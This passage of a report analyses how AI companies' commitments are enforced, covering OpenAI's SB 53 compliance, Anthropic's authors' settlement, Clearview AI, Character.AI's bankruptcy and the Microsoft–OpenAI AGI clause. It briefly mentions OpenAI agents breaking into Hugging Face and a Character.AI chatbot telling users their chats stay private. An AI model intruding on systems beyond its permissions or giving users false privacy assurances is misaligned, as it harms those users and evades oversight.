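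OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its safety frameworks and the reports published with each model. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the legal requirements. That answer understates the newer document's role, because OpenAI designated that document as the framework SB 53 requires the company to follow.

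The missing tier numbers are probably the weaker part of the accusation. The framework promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" but never clearly promises to publish the result for each model. OpenAI also disclosed the substance of its finding on hacking when it rated Astra as critical. The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to explain. The framework says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments by the time a model is released. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary unless it made no assessment, in which case it would have to argue that, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for Astra.

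These are accusations, not official findings, by a watchdog, the Midas Project, which cannot sue for the penalties itself. If a court agreed with it and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. In a statement on its subpoena of OpenAI, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. Its November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but the caption does not cite SB 53.

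### Raising the minimum

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have learned from the attack. It also has a commercial reason to prefer a stricter law, since caution would be less of a competitive disadvantage if the same rule bound its rivals.

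California has also begun to regulate the auditors who might check developers' claims. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to register with the state from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The White House accord lacks this kind of standard. But an ordinary audit fee presumably does not count as such an interest, so the conflict that PwC had at Facebook would remain.

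Neither law requires audits, although an audit can help a company reduce its liability for harm. On September 18 Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger AI safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved auditors on site at the leading companies, which would add the continuing supervision that SB 53 lacks. An on-site auditor could have found out in September whether OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control. But it would have checked OpenAI against the company's own framework, in which many promises apply only "as appropriate."

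## Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors

In its 2025 settlement with a group of authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion into escrow over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement's main promises are payments with due dates, so anyone who can see the account balance can check whether Anthropic kept them. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the authors have to rely mainly on the company's word that it did so. OpenAI's newer safety framework makes many of its promises only "as appropriate," so someone has to judge whether OpenAI kept them.

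### The ruling on training and piracy

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in a federal court in California, accusing it of copying their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that court documents also indicated the company had collected more than seven million pirated books from sites such as Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

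In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He called the use "exceedingly transformative," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but he did not extend the exception to downloading and keeping the pirated copies. Anthropic was due to face trial over those copies on December 1, 2025.

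### How a class action raised the stakes

In July 2025 Alsup let the three writers sue on behalf of everyone who owned the relevant rights in the pirated books. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports that this group included publishers as well as authors.

US law lets copyright owners claim *statutory damages*, an amount per work that they can recover without proving a loss. The ordinary minimum is $750, and the maximum, for willful infringement, is $150,000. If the three writers had owned ten books between them (an invented figure), they could have won between $7,500 and $1.5 million. For the 482,460 works in the final class, the range is about $362 million to $72 billion.

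The possible total was even higher during bargaining, before the parties agreed on a list of works. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that the class covered up to seven million books and that losing the trial could have bankrupted Anthropic. According to the Daily Journal, the company complained of facing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damages and warned an appeals court that the class ruling "sounds the death knell of the litigation."

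The authors also had reason to settle, because Anthropic had asked the appeals court to review the class ruling. If Anthropic had won, the authors would have lost most of their leverage. The two sides reached a deal in late August, about three months before the trial date.

### Payments that fall due by themselves

The parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) divides the $1.5 billion into four installments.

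| Installment | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Five business days after preliminary approval on September 25, 2025 | Paid |
| $300 million | Five business days after final approval on July 20, 2026 | Paid |
| $450 million plus interest | September 25, 2026, or earlier if Anthropic raises enough money | Paid August 19, 2026 |
| $450 million plus interest | September 25, 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raises enough money | Due early because of Anthropic's stock market listing |

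The last two payments can come due early if a sale of preferred stock raises at least $5 billion or if Anthropic has a "liquidity event," meaning either a stock market listing that raises at least $10 billion or a "liquidation transaction" as defined in its certificate of incorporation. Payment is then due within 30 days of the closing, though the third installment could not fall due until 30 days after final approval. These triggers protect the authors from waiting for their money while the company collects billions from investors. The liquidation trigger is the weakest because the agreement uses the certificate's definition "as amended from time to time," and the authors do not control the amendments.

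Anthropic made the third payment 30 days after final approval and 37 days before the fixed date. The payment would have been due then if the company had already closed a large enough financing, so the trigger probably worked as intended. Anthropic then went public and raised about $93.5 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). If the offering closed in November, the last $450 million is due by the end of December, almost nine months before the fixed date, without the authors having to negotiate or ask a judge for earlier payment.

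If Anthropic misses a payment, it has a 30-day grace period. After that it owes interest at the Treasury bill rate plus 9% a year, which on $450 million adds about $10 million over 90 days. If it still has not paid 90 days after the due date, everything it owes under the settlement becomes due at once. That threat was strongest early on, when missing the $300 million payment in July 2026 would have brought forward another $900 million. It has no effect on the last installment, because no later payment remains.

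These terms change what Anthropic owes without any new decision, but they do not guarantee payment. If the company refused to pay, the authors would need a court order, and if it went bankrupt, they might recover only part of what it still owed. The authors had given up their old claims by late August 2026, when 30% of the money had yet to be paid. The agreement does not list missed payments among the grounds for ending the settlement and returning to trial.

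Once money is in the escrow account, Anthropic can get it back only if the whole settlement collapses. The account may hold only bank deposits and US government-backed investments. Any unclaimed money goes to the other claimants, so Anthropic saves nothing when an author fails to file a claim. Anthropic also had to keep paying on schedule even if someone appealed the settlement's approval.

### Destroying the files

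Anthropic must destroy every file it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from those files, but it can keep its scans of purchased books. The deadline was 30 days after final judgment, which was August 19, 2026. Anthropic must then certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has done this.

Anthropic writes the certificate itself. The agreement does not specify what the certificate should contain, require Anthropic to file it with the court, or allow anyone to inspect the company's storage systems. The agreement also exempts files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve, and sets no later date for destroying them. Some of the files may fall under this exemption as evidence, because authors who left the class are suing the company over the same downloads.

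Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed two weeks after the deadline, gives the escrow balance ($1,074,903,166.44) but does not mention the destruction.

| Promise or statement | What shows whether it holds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay four installments | Balance of the escrow account | Extra interest, then the whole debt falls due |
| Pay early after raising money | Public filings for a stock market listing, mostly company announcements for a private share sale | The same |
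| Destroy the pirated files | Anthropic's certificate | The lawyers must find evidence and go to the judge |
| No commercially released model had the pirated libraries in its training data | Anthropic's statement in the agreement | The same |

Experts with access to live systems, like the technical committee in the Google search case, could search for leftover copies, but Anthropic has little to gain from secretly keeping any. The 2025 ruling allows it to buy and scan books, so if a copy costs $20 (an invented figure), keeping the pirated file saves $20. Authors could argue that a file kept after the deadline was a new infringement, worth at least $750 in statutory damages. A company that cares only about money would then comply if it saw more than a 2.7% chance (20/750) of having to pay. The chance may well be higher, since an employee or the evidence in another lawsuit could reveal the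 files. A company's own certificate would be much weaker protection if the files were worth more to it.

### What the authors gave up

The authors released claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books, including their use to train models. The release stops at August 25, 2025, and does not cover:

- anything Anthropic did after that date
- anything its models produce, whether before or after that date
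- books that are not on the list
- infringement by other companies

A novelist who finds that in 2024 Claude reproduced long passages of her book can therefore still sue. The settlement also gives Anthropic no license to train on any book. If the company buys a copy of a book and trains a new model on it in 2027, the author has the same rights as if there had been no settlement. Under Alsup's ruling those rights might not help the author much, but as Thubron points out, no appeals court will now review that ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

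### The judge's part

Federal judges must approve class settlements because most of the people they bind did not take part in the bargaining. In early September 2025 Judge Alsup delayed preliminary approval, partly because he had questions about how authors and publishers would divide the money. He approved the deal on September 25 on condition that the lawyers change the notice to class members (Alsup 2025, *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master*).

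Alsup later left the bench, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took over. Fiss's worry about judges who inherit a settlement matters less here, since a judge can check that $450 million has arrived without having heard the evidence of piracy. Martínez-Olguín's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports 350 valid, timely requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 works. She overruled all the objections but cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to $101.6 million. The reduction is worth about $190 for each work with a claim.

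Martínez-Olguín also held back 10% of the fee until the two sides file an account of how the money was distributed, which gives the authors' lawyers a reason to complete the distribution. Her judgment dismisses the case but reserves the court's power to enforce the settlement, which avoids the problem in *Kokkonen*. If Anthropic missed a payment or filed a false certificate, the lawyers could return to the same court without starting a new case.

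### Getting the money to authors

Anthropic had paid 70% of the total by August 19, but the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled the first payments to claimants for the week of November 23. Infobae reports that the novelist Courtney Milan has received her first payment and expects the rest early in 2027. Claimants filed for 449,731 works, or 93% of the list. The first payment should come to about $2,204 per work, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates that the second will add around $930.

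Appeals could have delayed all this. Law firms that had received no share of the fees filed two appeals just before the deadline. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, notes that one was worded as an appeal against the whole judgment, although the firms said they would focus on fees. The agreement lets payments go ahead if the only appeals concern fees, and both sides agreed that this was the case. An objector also tried to appeal, but mailed the request six days after the deadline.

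Disputes between authors and publishers are harder to settle. The default is an equal split if the publisher still holds the rights, but this does not apply to textbooks and other educational works. *Accord Anthropic* (Gary, 2026) reports that an association of textbook authors told the court in October that some publishers were claiming 85% to 95% of the money. Whether they are entitled to it depends on their contracts, some of which are decades old. A publisher can spread its legal costs over hundreds of titles, while an author with one book might pay a lawyer more than the claim is worth. Galanter described this advantage of repeat players over one-shotters, which the class action was supposed to remove. If the two sides cannot agree, a special master (a neutral appointed by the court) decides, and nobody can appeal.

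### What authors think of it

Bartz called the settlement "an important first step toward accountability," the Los Angeles Times reports. Graeber told NPR he was proud of holding the class together against a much larger opponent, but had turned down so much work during the case that he was "much poorer for this settlement" (NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026)). Anthropic emphasized that the court had found training on books to be fair use.

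Many objectors thought the sum too low. It comes to about $3,100 per listed work before fees, or 2% of the statutory maximum, but the most common award in copyright cases is $750. If the authors had an even chance of winning at trial and keeping the award on appeal, the jury would have had to award more than about $6,200 per work, or $3 billion in total, to make a trial worthwhile. A jury might have done so, but Martínez-Olguín warned that courts sometimes reduce enormous class awards on constitutional grounds. Authors could opt out of the settlement, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who did so have filed a group of lawsuits.

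Others objected that the settlement left them out. The list covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and some authors missed out because their publishers had never registered their books. They keep their claims, but without timely registration they generally cannot seek statutory damages, so few could afford to sue alone. Authors also complained to Writer Beware about the half of the payments that goes to publishers. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million.

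### Terms for the future

The settlement needs no monitor because it requires so little of Anthropic from now on. Some objectors wanted more, including a licensing scheme, credit for authors in Claude's answers, the deletion of models, and an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement. Each would have been hard to enforce without continuing supervision. To check that Claude credited its sources, for example, someone would have to test its answers after every update. Google's commitments to French news publishers, which cover continuing use, needed data reports, a trustee and arbitration.

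A class action may also be a poor way to get such terms. Another court rejected a proposed settlement over Google's scanning of books because it would have released future claims. Alsup contrasted the Anthropic settlement with that one when he approved it. A licensing scheme would have to give Anthropic permission for future use on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom might not know about the scheme.

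The settlement now looks small next to Anthropic's resources, at about 1.6% of what the company raised by going public. It may still discourage other developers from downloading pirated books, since buying and scanning books is cheaper than paying $3,000 for each one. The settlement does not make them pay authors for training on lawfully bought copies. That question remains open in other cases, including music publishers' suits against Anthropic over both training and the models' outputs (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*).

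## Clearview AI and Character.AI: commitments by companies that may not last

Anthropic could promise authors $1.5 billion and pay most of it within a year because investors were offering the company far more. Two smaller companies had little money when they made their promises. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to government agencies, offered a share of its future value to the people whose photos it had collected. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI versions of fictional and famous people, settled with families who blamed its chatbots for harming their children, and filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

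The deterrence condition, *d* × *e* × *S* > *g*, assumes that the developer can pay *S*. If a company with $50 million faces a $200 million penalty, it can lose at most $50 million, and its owners usually don't have to pay the rest. A company that expects to close or be sold soon also has little future business to protect, which weakens the incentive that Telser's self-enforcing agreements rely on.

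### What Clearview promised the ACLU

Clearview copies photographs from public websites and converts each face into a set of measurements called a facial vector. A customer who uploads a stranger's picture gets other photos of that person, with links to their source pages. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued Clearview under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires most private companies to get people's consent before collecting such data. The two sides signed the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* in May 2022, and a judge included its main restrictions in the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022).

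| Clearview must | Until | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep private companies and individuals out of its face database, nationwide | No end date, but the ban lapses if a change in the law permits such access | Uses that the Illinois act exempts, such as by banks and government contractors, or that meet its consent rules |
| Keep out Illinois state and local agencies, including the police | May 11, 2027 | Federal agencies and other states' agencies may still use it |
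| Screen out photos whose data places them in Illinois | May 11, 2027 | "To the best of Clearview's ability" |
| Let Illinois residents opt out of search results | No end date | The resident has to submit a photo |
| Delete the facial vectors it made before it stopped serving private customers | 14 days after other lawsuits no longer require it to keep them | Clearview may create them again for its government work |

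The last exception makes the promise to delete ineffective, because Clearview can recompute the vectors from the same photos. The first exception is a self-executing term that favors the company. Under the order, the ban "will no longer be applicable" after a suitable change in the law, although Clearview may also ask the judge to dissolve it and the ACLU may object.

A breach would be hard to detect because the settlement provides for no monitor, audit or regular report. If Clearview secretly sold access to a department store, only the two companies would be sure to know, and neither would want to tell the ACLU. The ACLU would have to hope for a leak, a former employee who talks, documents from another lawsuit, or a news report like the New York Times exposé that first brought Clearview's practices to wide attention in January 2020. Sales to the Illinois police would be easier to find, since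 anyone can ask a police department for its contracts, but a free trial for one officer might leave no contract. Illinois residents who opt out of Clearview's search results cannot check whether the opt-out worked, because they have no access to the search engine. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, who heard the later class action, sympathized with a different complaint, that people must give Clearview a photo of their face to opt out (Biometric Update's *Clearview fights to give away 23% of facial recognition business*).

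The ACLU is better placed once it has evidence of a breach. The judge retained jurisdiction, so the ACLU can go straight back to court. Its promise not to sue Clearview again also depends on Clearview's compliance, so a breach would free it to bring a new suit. Nobody outside the settlement can enforce it, including a shopper whose face the store had searched.

Clearview probably has little reason to cheat because it gave up so little. In a 2022 press release, the company called the settlement a "huge win" that required no changes to its business model, and said it could still sell companies its matching algorithm without the database. It already did not serve the Illinois police. In the model, *d* is low, but *g* is also low, at least until selling to private companies becomes more tempting.

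### A share of the company instead of cash

Other people sued Clearview for money, and a court combined eleven of their cases in Chicago. Judge Coleman approved a settlement in March 2025. The appeals court's opinion by Hamilton (2026), *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, describes its terms. Clearview would pay the class the value of a 23% stake in the company as of September 6, 2023. The settlement set no fixed sum or payment date. Clearview would pay if it listed its shares on a stock market, merged with another company or sold itself.

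In case Clearview never did any of these things, the settlement allowed a settlement master, the retired magistrate judge Sidney Schenkier, to sell the stake to someone else at a commercially reasonable price. He could instead demand, by September 30, 2027, 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the settlement's final approval. He could inspect the company's books and had a fiduciary duty to act in the class's interest.

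The fallback, 17% of Clearview's revenue, was probably worth far less than the 23% stake. The lawyers for the class put Clearview's value in January 2024 at about $225 million, which makes the stake worth $51.75 million. For the fallback to match that, Clearview would have had to take in $304 million in the two and a half years before the deadline, or about $120 million a year. If it took in $20 million a year (an invented figure), the class would get about $8.6 million. Any new investors would dilute the stake, as they would the founders' shares. If they received new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company, the stake would fall from 23% to 18.4%.

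Margaret Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this arrangement a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way for plaintiffs' lawyers to recover something from companies that cannot pay a judgment. Like the early-payment triggers in Anthropic's settlement, it gives plaintiffs a claim on money the company may raise later, but Anthropic owed its full $1.5 billion by September 2027 whether or not it raised anything.

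### Why a poor defendant can have the stronger hand

Under the Illinois act, a company can owe $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Clearview's database held millions of faces, so a jury could have awarded billions of dollars. The mediator, retired judge Wayne Andersen, said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. According to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, Clearview's government contracts had dried up during the litigation, and in a bankruptcy several secured creditors would have come before the class.

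Suppose that Clearview is worth $225 million as a running business, but that a liquidator could sell its assets for only $40 million, of which $15 million would go to secured lenders (the last two figures are invented). The class has an even chance of winning $500 million at trial. That chance would be worth $250 million against a company that could pay the full verdict, but it is worth only $12.5 million against Clearview, because the class could collect at most the $25 million left after the lenders are paid. A verdict ten times as large would not change this. A class that wants money should therefore accept any offer above $12.5 million.

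Clearview's owners also have an even chance of losing the whole $225 million business at trial, so they should be willing to give up as much as $112.5 million to avoid one. A 23% stake falls between the class's figure and theirs. The lawyers for the class wrote that the two sides were "trapped together on a sinking ship" (Legal Newsline's *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*). The company's poverty does not let it refuse to pay anything, but it greatly lowers the amount needed to settle. It also limits how much the class can usefully demand. Andersen warned that too large a stake would scare off the investors Clearview needed to survive.

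A plaintiff who does not care about money can make a more frightening threat. Galanter saw this advantage in some one-shotters, litigants who rarely go to court. Some class members told Coleman that they would rather see Clearview go bankrupt than own part of it. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal. Their lawyers had variously proposed settling for limits on Clearview's conduct, bankrupting the company, or suing its customers instead. The lead lawyers replaced all eight with four people who accepted the deal.

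A stake also gives the victims a reason to want the business to grow. An order stopping Clearview from collecting faces would have cut the value of their shares, so the class settlement placed no new limits on what the company does. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the settlement forced people to endorse the activity they had sued over, possibly for nothing. A group of states from both parties called the deal inherently unfair without such limits, and said that Clearview should at least have to let everyone in the country opt out (Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025)).

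The Seventh Circuit appeals court rejected these objections in July 2026. Stopping Clearview would almost certainly have required a trial that the class might have lost, and the ACLU's settlement had already weakened the best case for an order. Any payment in shares has an uncertain value. But the court cancelled the approval because of how the lawyers had divided the money. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. All the people who had signed for the class came from the favored states, so nobody had bargained for the rest of the country.

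The class therefore has no settlement in force. The case is back with the district court, and no new deal seems to have become public by early December 2026. Hamilton wrote that if the parties return with similar terms, the district judge must examine Clearview's finances directly, which Coleman had not done. The parties would also need a new deadline for the cash demand, because if a judge approved the same terms in July 2027, the master could claim a share of only three months' revenue instead of thirty.

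### Character.AI: settlements, limits and bankruptcy

Clearview has survived its lawsuits so far, but Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, did not survive its own. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed a deep attachment to one of its chatbots. *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) lists three more suits by other families, including one over the death of a 13-year-old girl.

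On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, alleged that this was not a complete ban and that the company had no effective way to check ages. The limit was the company's own policy, so the company could change it at any time.

In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which employs both founders. The defendants also settled four cases from New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the terms were not available. In October CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* still described the settlements with five families as preliminary, and it is not publicly clear whether the families have been paid.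 They are much more likely to get their money if Google agreed to pay all or part of it than if they depend on Character.AI.

Several states had been investigating Character.AI since 2024 and negotiating with it over safety, but they had no agreement when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. Character.AI proposed to license its technology to Disney for $20 million and find a buyer for the rest. Disney had already moved to hire most of its staff, so the people who ran its safety systems might not move with those systems to the new owner.

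Two days later, 40 state attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They wanted to warn everyone involved about the problems that any sale would have to address, and cited how quickly bankruptcy cases move (National Law Review, 2026). They asked that any buyer be required to check users' ages, restrict minors' chats, respond to users in crisis and let people delete their data (UA.News, *40 US state attorneys general demand data protections from Character.AI*). New York's attorney general had found 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of tests on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 (Ryan, 2026, *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*). The company disputed the description of its safety practices.

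### Which promises a buyer has to keep

Bankruptcy law treats a company's promises very differently depending on their legal form.

| Form of promise | Example | Effect on a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | Clearview's ban on private customers | Binds a successor, who can ask the judge to change it |
| Privacy policy | Character.AI's statement that it does not sell personal information for money | The bankruptcy judge has to consider it, but can approve a sale with conditions |
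| Private contract | A safety promise in a family's settlement, if there is one | Binds the buyer only if it takes the contract over |
| Voluntary policy | The limit on chats for under-18s | None |

Court orders hold up best in bankruptcy because bankruptcy mainly reduces debts, and an order not to do something is usually not a debt. The ACLU's settlement expressly binds Clearview's successors, so a company that took over the whole business would inherit the ban. A buyer of only the database might argue that it was not a successor. Bankruptcy judges can also allow assets to be sold free of many claims against the old owner, so it is safest for the judge to repeat the restriction in the order approving the sale.

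A private contract gives much less protection in bankruptcy. The buyer picks the contracts it wants, and the bankrupt company can abandon most of the others. Abandoning a contract counts as a breach, but the other side typically has only a claim for money, which ranks behind secured lenders. A family that accepted a smaller payment in return for a promise of better age checks could lose the checks and recover only a small fraction of its claim.

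Bankruptcy law has a special procedure for privacy policies. If a bankrupt company's policy forbids giving personal data to outsiders, the company generally cannot sell the data in breach of that policy until a consumer privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the judge has approved it. The ombudsman advises the judge but cannot block the sale.

Character.AI's policy was ambiguous. It allowed the company to disclose user data in a sale of the business, but its website said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." According to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), one of the company's chatbots had also produced the message "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected to the sale,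 and on November 17 the judge ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. He chose the company's version of the order, which gave the ombudsman a narrower job than the states had proposed (Sullivan, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*, 2026).

The ombudsman's job was to report on what users might lose in the sale and how to reduce the loss, which does not cover the limits on minors' chats very well. Alaska's acting attorney general worried that those limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future buyer could reverse them (Alaska Native News (2026)). The concern seems right, since a new owner that needs revenue would have an obvious reason to let teenagers back in, and no contract or order would stop it. New laws on chatbot safety would help because they bind whoever runs the service, regardless of what the previous owner promised. Qazinform's *Character.AI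 data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) notes that such laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on January 1, 2027.

The genetic testing company 23andMe shows how states can strengthen a weak promise. When it went bankrupt, states wanted each customer's express consent before a sale of genetic data, but the company said this was impractical with 13 million customers. Several states then agreed not to oppose a sale to a nonprofit controlled by the company's founder, provided that customers kept a perpetual right to delete their data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In October 2026 California obtained a settlement under which that right applies regardless of who owns the company, as Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports. Deletion works well as a condition of sale because customers can use it without waiting for an official,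 although they cannot see whether every copy is gone.

### The December sale

On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as its opening bidder. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million for a business whose records included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that, according to the states, the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to honor the old privacy commitments or users' deletion requests. On November 24, a group that had grown to 42 attorneys general asked the judge to reject the terms, or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder anyway, according to KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI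 company from selling private conversations* (2026).

The auction was set for December 1. The next day the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Disney would get its license for $20 million. The app's buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. As of December 5 neither sale was final, and the judge was due to consider them on December 7.

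The exclusion of minors looks like a concession to the states, though it meets only part of their minimum request, which also covered other sensitive data. The states had no signed agreement with the company, but they had some leverage because they could delay a sale that it needed quickly. The exclusion would miss children who registered with a false age, since they count as adults. The data left out of the sale also still exists, and a company without staff or income is poorly placed to protect it.

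About 19 million US accounts registered to adults would go to the buyer. Character.AI says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer," because the chats move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts (Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). The distinction is fair, and Crowell & Moring also think a sale to a company in the same business is easier to defend. But Character.AI's explanation covers only what the buyer will do at first. Only a condition in the judge's order could reliably stop the buyer from reselling the chats two years later.

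### What secrecy does to verification

The families' settlements also raise a problem separate from money, because the public cannot see their terms. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of them requires a crisis message whenever a young user mentions suicide. A parent, state investigator, or journalist who noticed that the message never appeared would not know that Character.AI had broken a promise. The chance of detection, *d*, falls to the chance that one of the few people who have read the settlement notices, and confidentiality might stop them from speaking about it. If the settlements contain no safety terms, the public cannot know that either. After settling, the families' lawyers and Character.AI issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps," but readers cannot tell whether the settlement required any of them.

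Families have good reasons to want privacy, and a defendant may pay more for silence. But a settlement can keep the amount and the family's details confidential while making the company's obligations public. With even a short public list of safety duties, the states would have known in October 2026 what to ask the next owner to accept.

Character.AI also wanted to keep the investor behind Smirks and Pangs secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal sensitive plans and hurt the buyer's ability to compete (Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026)). CNA later named the backer as Octave, a venture fund. The states said that the contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn, and that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not. If they are right, the buyer knew more about the risks to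 users than the judge who had to approve the sale. Judges can review confidential papers without publishing them, so Character.AI could have given the court this information and still protected its business secrets.

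## The clause on artificial general intelligence between Microsoft and OpenAI

Clearview and Character.AI might not have had the money to keep their promises, but money was not the difficulty for Microsoft and OpenAI. Their contract contained the best-known trigger in the AI industry, under which Microsoft would have no right to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) if OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI never declared that it had achieved AGI, and the companies dropped the clause in April 2026.

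### A license that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the announcement from that July, in which OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies." On a later web page, quoted in Fortune (2024), OpenAI stated more explicitly that its board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft." IP (intellectual property) here means the models and the methods behind them.

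The clause let OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, raise money from a large company without promising it the technology that the nonprofit most wanted to use for everyone's benefit. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause became much more threatening to Microsoft as it invested about $13 billion and built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models.

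The clause looked self-executing on paper, since Microsoft's rights would end at AGI without a lawsuit or a regulator's order. But it depended on OpenAI's board deciding whether the contract's definition of AGI had been met. That definition became public when the 2019 contract was an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. As The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, AGI meant "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

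The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone could measure if a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work before companies had put it to use, and notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations earn only 40% of all wages. OpenAI could declare AGI by counting occupations, Microsoft could deny it by counting wages, and the contract's definition would not settle which was right.

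OpenAI also had a stake in its board's decision. Fortune (2025) describes the board's power as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and says that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft had some influence over who sat on the board. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he and three Microsoft executives, including the chief executive, Satya Nadella, vetted possible replacement directors by text message, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, which summarizes GeekWire's account of more than 200 documents, many from Musk's lawsuit.

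A declaration that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence would probably have started a lawsuit. Microsoft could have argued that OpenAI's board had not used its power in good faith, and a judge would have had to interpret "most economically valuable work." While Microsoft was the only cloud provider, the disputed system would also have been in its data centers. OpenAI would have had to rely on Microsoft to comply with the clause or on a court to enforce it.

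### The reported profit threshold

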